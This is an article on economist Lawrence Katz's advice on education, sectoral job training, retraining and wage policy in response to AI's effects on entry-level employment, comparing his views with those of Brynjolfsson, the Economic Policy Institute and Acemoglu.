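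Other critics blame higher interest rates, which also began to rise before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson replies that construction and other occupations sensitive to interest rates are among the least exposed to AI. He also says the pattern remained when his team excluded the whole technology sector and when it isolated the effects of remote work.

The timing Deming points to is strong evidence that AI did not start the decline, but weaker evidence about what has happened since. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell 2.8 percent in the year to April 2024 and has fallen by more than 4 percent a year on average since. A one-time move to remote work would more naturally cause a drop that levels off, whereas AI kept improving throughout. Most likely, other causes came first and AI has added to them, though nobody has convincingly measured how much each contributed.

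Humlum objects that if AI were replacing beginners, the companies that use it most should be hiring fewer of them. He points to a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the financial company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. Among the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew 12 percent in the two years after adoption. But fast-growing firms may be the most willing to spend on AI, and some of their growth may come at the expense of competitors that are cutting staff.

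Mass layoffs have not come either. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects another year of a "low-hire, low-fire" job market. In such a market, most people keep their jobs and those looking for a first job suffer most, with or without AI.

Brynjolfsson, Deming and Humlum disagree less about the future. In July 2026 all three signed an open letter warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and might displace workers on a large scale. They also told Gaines they were optimistic. Deming expects AI to do more good than harm, after a transition he thinks will be "very bumpy and messy".

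## What Katz would have schools and governments do

Katz gave his fullest advice to students in the 2014 PBS interview. He said any young person would want a strong liberal arts education because it leaves many directions open. A humanities major who had also learned some science and analytics might do better than a graduate of a traditional business program. He said the ability to deal with new situations and unstructured problems, or "what can't be turned into an algorithm", would matter most. He also wanted students to learn a skill that employers would pay for right away, as insurance while they tried riskier things and moved between jobs until they found a niche.

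AI has weakened the main reason for this advice. In 2014, computers usually could not solve a problem that nobody could turn into an algorithm. By 2025, Katz counted data analysis, which had been the practical half of his advice to humanities majors, among the tasks that AI could learn.

His other argument for breadth has held up better. An education that suits many jobs is safer when nobody can tell which will last, and AI has made that harder to predict. Katz also wanted schools to teach people to work together, not only to do well on standardized tests. Demand for analytical skills alone slowed in the 2000s, but a 2017 paper by Deming, which Katz cites, found that the rewards for combining them with social skills rose. Moving between jobs to find a niche has become harder, since it depends on employers hiring beginners.

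### Learning tied to a workplace

When an interviewer asked about apprenticeships at a BMW plant in South Carolina, Katz said that traditional apprenticeships had served a small group of Americans well. But he said expanding them would not do much about inequality or unemployment, because they train people for jobs that are likely to become obsolete. He preferred what he called contextual learning, which combines a broad education with a trade that is valuable today. A student might take biology and spend part of each week working in a hospital. She might then become a health technician, a doctor, or a banker who invests in drug companies.

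His example was the Career Academy, a small school within a high school that teaches academic subjects around a career theme and arranges work with local employers. The research organization MDRC ran a trial in nine high schools, assigning places to students at random. In *Career Academies*, Kemple followed more than 1,400 of these students for eight years after their expected graduation. Those with a place earned 11 percent more than the control group, or $2,088 a year in 2006 dollars. The gains were concentrated among young men, who earned 17 percent more.

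Katz said that these students also "went further in school", but the trial does not support that. More than 90 percent of each group finished high school or an equivalent, and about half of each group completed a college degree or other postsecondary credential. The academies therefore raised pay without raising the number of credentials. Katz's wage equation sorts workers by how much schooling they have, so it would not capture this kind of improvement. The pay gains may also be hard to repeat widely, since Kemple warns that few places have run academies on a large scale without dropping some of their main features.

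### Sectoral employment programs

Katz has studied sectoral employment programs, which train people for jobs in one industry with strong demand. Most participants have no college degree. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021; published in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2022) reviews four randomized trials with 6,465 participants in total. The programs screened applicants for motivation and basic skills, and places then went at random to some of those who passed. Those given a place received training in a trade and in general work skills, help finding a job and often some support afterwards.

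| Trial | Training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | Four providers, in IT, health care, manufacturing and other industries | 14% | 12% in year 6 |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Three providers, in computer repair, medical office work, construction and other fields | 29% | No later data |
| Year Up | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, mainly in IT and business, for ages 18 to 24 | 38% | 34% in year 5 |
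| Project Quest | One to three years of health care courses at community colleges | Slightly negative, with most still studying | 15% in year 11 |

*Gains compare everyone offered a place with the control group. Source: Katz and colleagues.*

WorkAdvance participants' earnings gains came mostly from better-paid jobs. Over the second and third years of the program, they worked in only 5 percent more quarters than the control group but earned 13 percent more. Most earlier American training programs had smaller effects, which tended to fade.

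The choice of industry mattered a lot. Per Scholas, a New York provider that trains people for IT jobs in 15 weeks, raised annual earnings by $4,877, or 31 percent. It cost about $4,500 more per person than the services the control group used, and raised earnings by nearly $29,000 over five years. St. Nick's Alliance, also in New York, trained people for pest control and environmental cleanup. It got more of them into those industries but did not raise their earnings, because the jobs paid about the same as the ones they would otherwise have had.

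Katz and colleagues think employers provide too little of this training because workers can take their new skills to a competitor. They also report three later health care programs that produced no detectable gain within three years. Participants in those programs received little more training than the control group did, and the training prepared them for lower-paid jobs than Project Quest's training did.

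### Retraining workers exposed to AI

All of these trials enrolled people years before generative AI. Among Per Scholas trainees who went into IT, the most common job was computer user support, and AI can now do much of that work. Per Scholas has adapted before. In the early 2000s it taught people to repair and refurbish computers, and a decade later a wider range of IT skills, with large gains both times. To adapt again, it would need to find other well-paid jobs that a beginner can learn in a few months.

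In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) study retraining for workers whose jobs AI might take. They use records of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023 to compare each trainee with a similar worker who received only help with job hunting. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter, roughly 15 percent of what the average trainee had earned before training. Those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained 29 percent less than those who pursued more general skills. This fits Katz's advice to keep training broad.

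However, caseworkers decided who could train, so the study was not a randomized trial. It also covers only people with earnings in each of the three quarters after the program, so it leaves out anyone who trained and found no work. For most of the years studied, the jobs it counts as exposed to AI were at risk mainly from conventional software.

The randomized evidence on job training in general is less encouraging. *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, combines 56 randomized US studies. On average, offering someone a place raised their earnings by about $1,000 a year and cost about $13,000. Sectoral programs did several times better, but attempts to copy them often failed. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff of Anthropic conclude that existing programs would probably fall short if AI displaced workers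 at scale. They recommend expanding one leading program quickly for a specific group of workers and measuring the results.

Jacobs (2025) points out in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* that even a successful program may only change who gets the good jobs, without creating more of them. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that a trial comparing trainees with a control group cannot show whether a trainee took a job that someone else would have had. They expect this to happen less in growing industries, and cite a French experiment in which help with job hunting made it harder for other job seekers to find work only where unemployment was high. Hyman and colleagues likewise found that most of the gains came in recent years, when employers were short of workers. Retraining would therefore probably work worst during a wave of AI layoffs, when people would need it most.

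### More places at good public universities

Katz's largest proposal is public spending on education after high school. He told the IMF that the United States could have done for college and vocational education what the high school movement did for secondary schools, but "left it to families". He wants more money for state universities, vocational education and sectoral employment programs. He does not want more for-profit colleges. His research found that employers hardly value their degrees.

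At Jackson Hole, he explained why the kind of college matters. According to the Kansas City Fed's transcript, he said that elite state universities and private colleges had barely added places in 30 or 40 years, despite population growth and an increase in foreign students. The growth of less selective colleges, he said, had helped to push down wages for the lowest-paid graduates, but students who barely got into a state research university still benefited enormously. Studies that Katz and colleagues cite support this by comparing applicants just above and just below a public university's admission cutoff. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so the difference in their later earnings shows the effect of being admitted.

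Katz cites Canada as evidence that a whole country could do better. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, pointed out at Jackson Hole that college is cheaper in Canada than in the United States, more people attend, and both the wage premium for graduates and inequality are lower. Katz replied that demand for graduates had changed in similar ways in both countries, but Canada had kept expanding education and hadn't seen the same growth in inequality. He said other countries that avoided the American slowdown in schooling also saw smaller increases in inequality from the 1980s to the 2000s, though the pattern since then looks "a little bit different".

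The comparison is useful because the two economies are so alike, but it cannot isolate the effect of education, because Canada also kept a much larger share of its workers in unions. Macklem also wondered whether the lower premium was discouraging Canadians from earning advanced degrees. Katz did not answer directly, but said the market for people with postgraduate degrees covers all of North America, so top Canadians also have American opportunities.

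AI makes the return on new university places harder to predict. The evidence on admission cutoffs comes from students who are now well into their careers, and a student who enters in 2027 will graduate into a different job market. In Katz's wage equation, more graduates always narrow the pay gap between graduates and other workers. If AI is also reducing demand for graduates, the gap will narrow faster, but each new graduate will gain less from the degree. His hopeful scenario, in which AI makes elite expertise less scarce, would reduce the need for more elite places.

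AI could also affect how much students learn. In 2025 Katz listed two hopes for AI in education, personalization and teaching at the right level, which means fitting lessons to what a child knows instead of the child's age. He also listed concerns about screen time and "cheating", a word he put in quotation marks. He did not say whether the hopes or the concerns would matter more. If AI tutors work, the supply of skilled workers could grow faster without new universities. If students have AI do their assignments, the number of graduates could keep growing without any growth in their skills.

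### Wages, benefits and bargaining power

Katz did not think education would be enough. In 2014 he said that a higher minimum wage and a more generous earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low earners, were "going to be necessary", because not everyone would succeed in the artisan economy and many routine jobs would remain. He also wanted a safety net so that people could take risks, especially health coverage, because someone who starts a catering business has no employer to provide it.

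The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, would start with workers' bargaining power. It argues that changing jobs is hard enough to let employers pay less than they would in a competitive market. In its view, technology allows a wide range of wages, and unions, laws and the unemployment rate determine where in that range pay falls. Trucking companies, for example, use tracking devices to avoid paying drivers for time not spent moving cargo, but the same devices could prove how long drivers wait at ports without pay. The institute also points to the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading quickly but low unemployment brought healthy wage growth for most workers.

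It therefore calls for stronger unions, more generous social insurance and low unemployment. It argues that labor policies written specifically for AI would be of little use, though it supports unions negotiating over AI, as Hollywood's writers did.

Katz agrees with much of this. He told the IMF that weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and domestic outsourcing all contributed to inequality. He also led a Harvard committee whose 2001 report resulted in equal wages and benefits for the university's outsourced workers. His explanation of why employers provide too little training relies on one of the institute's main ideas, that employers can pay workers less than their work is worth. A certificate that a whole industry recognizes also gives a worker some bargaining power, because it makes leaving easier.

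Katz and the institute disagree about how much education matters. Katz attributes 50 to 60 percent of the rise in US wage inequality since 1980 to the supply of educated workers falling behind demand. The institute thinks explanations based on skills and technology have distracted policymakers from employers' power. They disagree less about recent years, since both say the college wage premium has been roughly flat and Katz gives education a much smaller role after 2000. The institute's remedies also depend on employers needing workers. A union can win a share of AI's gains by threatening to strike, but the threat weakens if AI can do its members' jobs.

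### Steering AI itself

Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson want to change what AI companies build. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) summarizes their case for "pro-worker" AI, which they define as AI that expands what people can do and makes their skills more valuable. Of the five kinds of technology they distinguish, they consider only the kind that creates new tasks unambiguously good for workers. That excludes technology that levels expertise by letting less skilled people do what experts do, though Katz's hopeful scenario depends on such technology.

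In their view, the market produces too little pro-worker AI because a few companies dominate the industry, sell automation and are pursuing artificial general intelligence. They want the government to support alternatives with grants, starting in health care and education, where it has the most influence. They also propose reducing imbalances in the tax code, giving workers ownership of their expertise and data, and removing licensing rules that stop people from taking on new tasks. Acemoglu doubts that government can do this alone and wants researchers in the industry to change their priorities.

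Katz has not proposed anything like this in his public remarks on AI. He mostly takes the technology as given and asks how people can complement it. He came closest in 2014, when he wanted Medicare and Medicaid to pay more for skilled care of the elderly. That would also have used public money to make workers' skills more valuable.

The difference matters most if AI becomes very productive. Katz expects such AI to create new jobs and industries, while Acemoglu and his co-authors doubt it will unless someone designs it to give people new tasks. Their proposal addresses a risk that Katz's training programs cannot, since nobody can train for jobs that do not exist. But it requires officials to predict how a tool will affect work, and many tools have mixed effects. A coding agent, for example, can replace a programmer but also let a nurse build software for her own ward.
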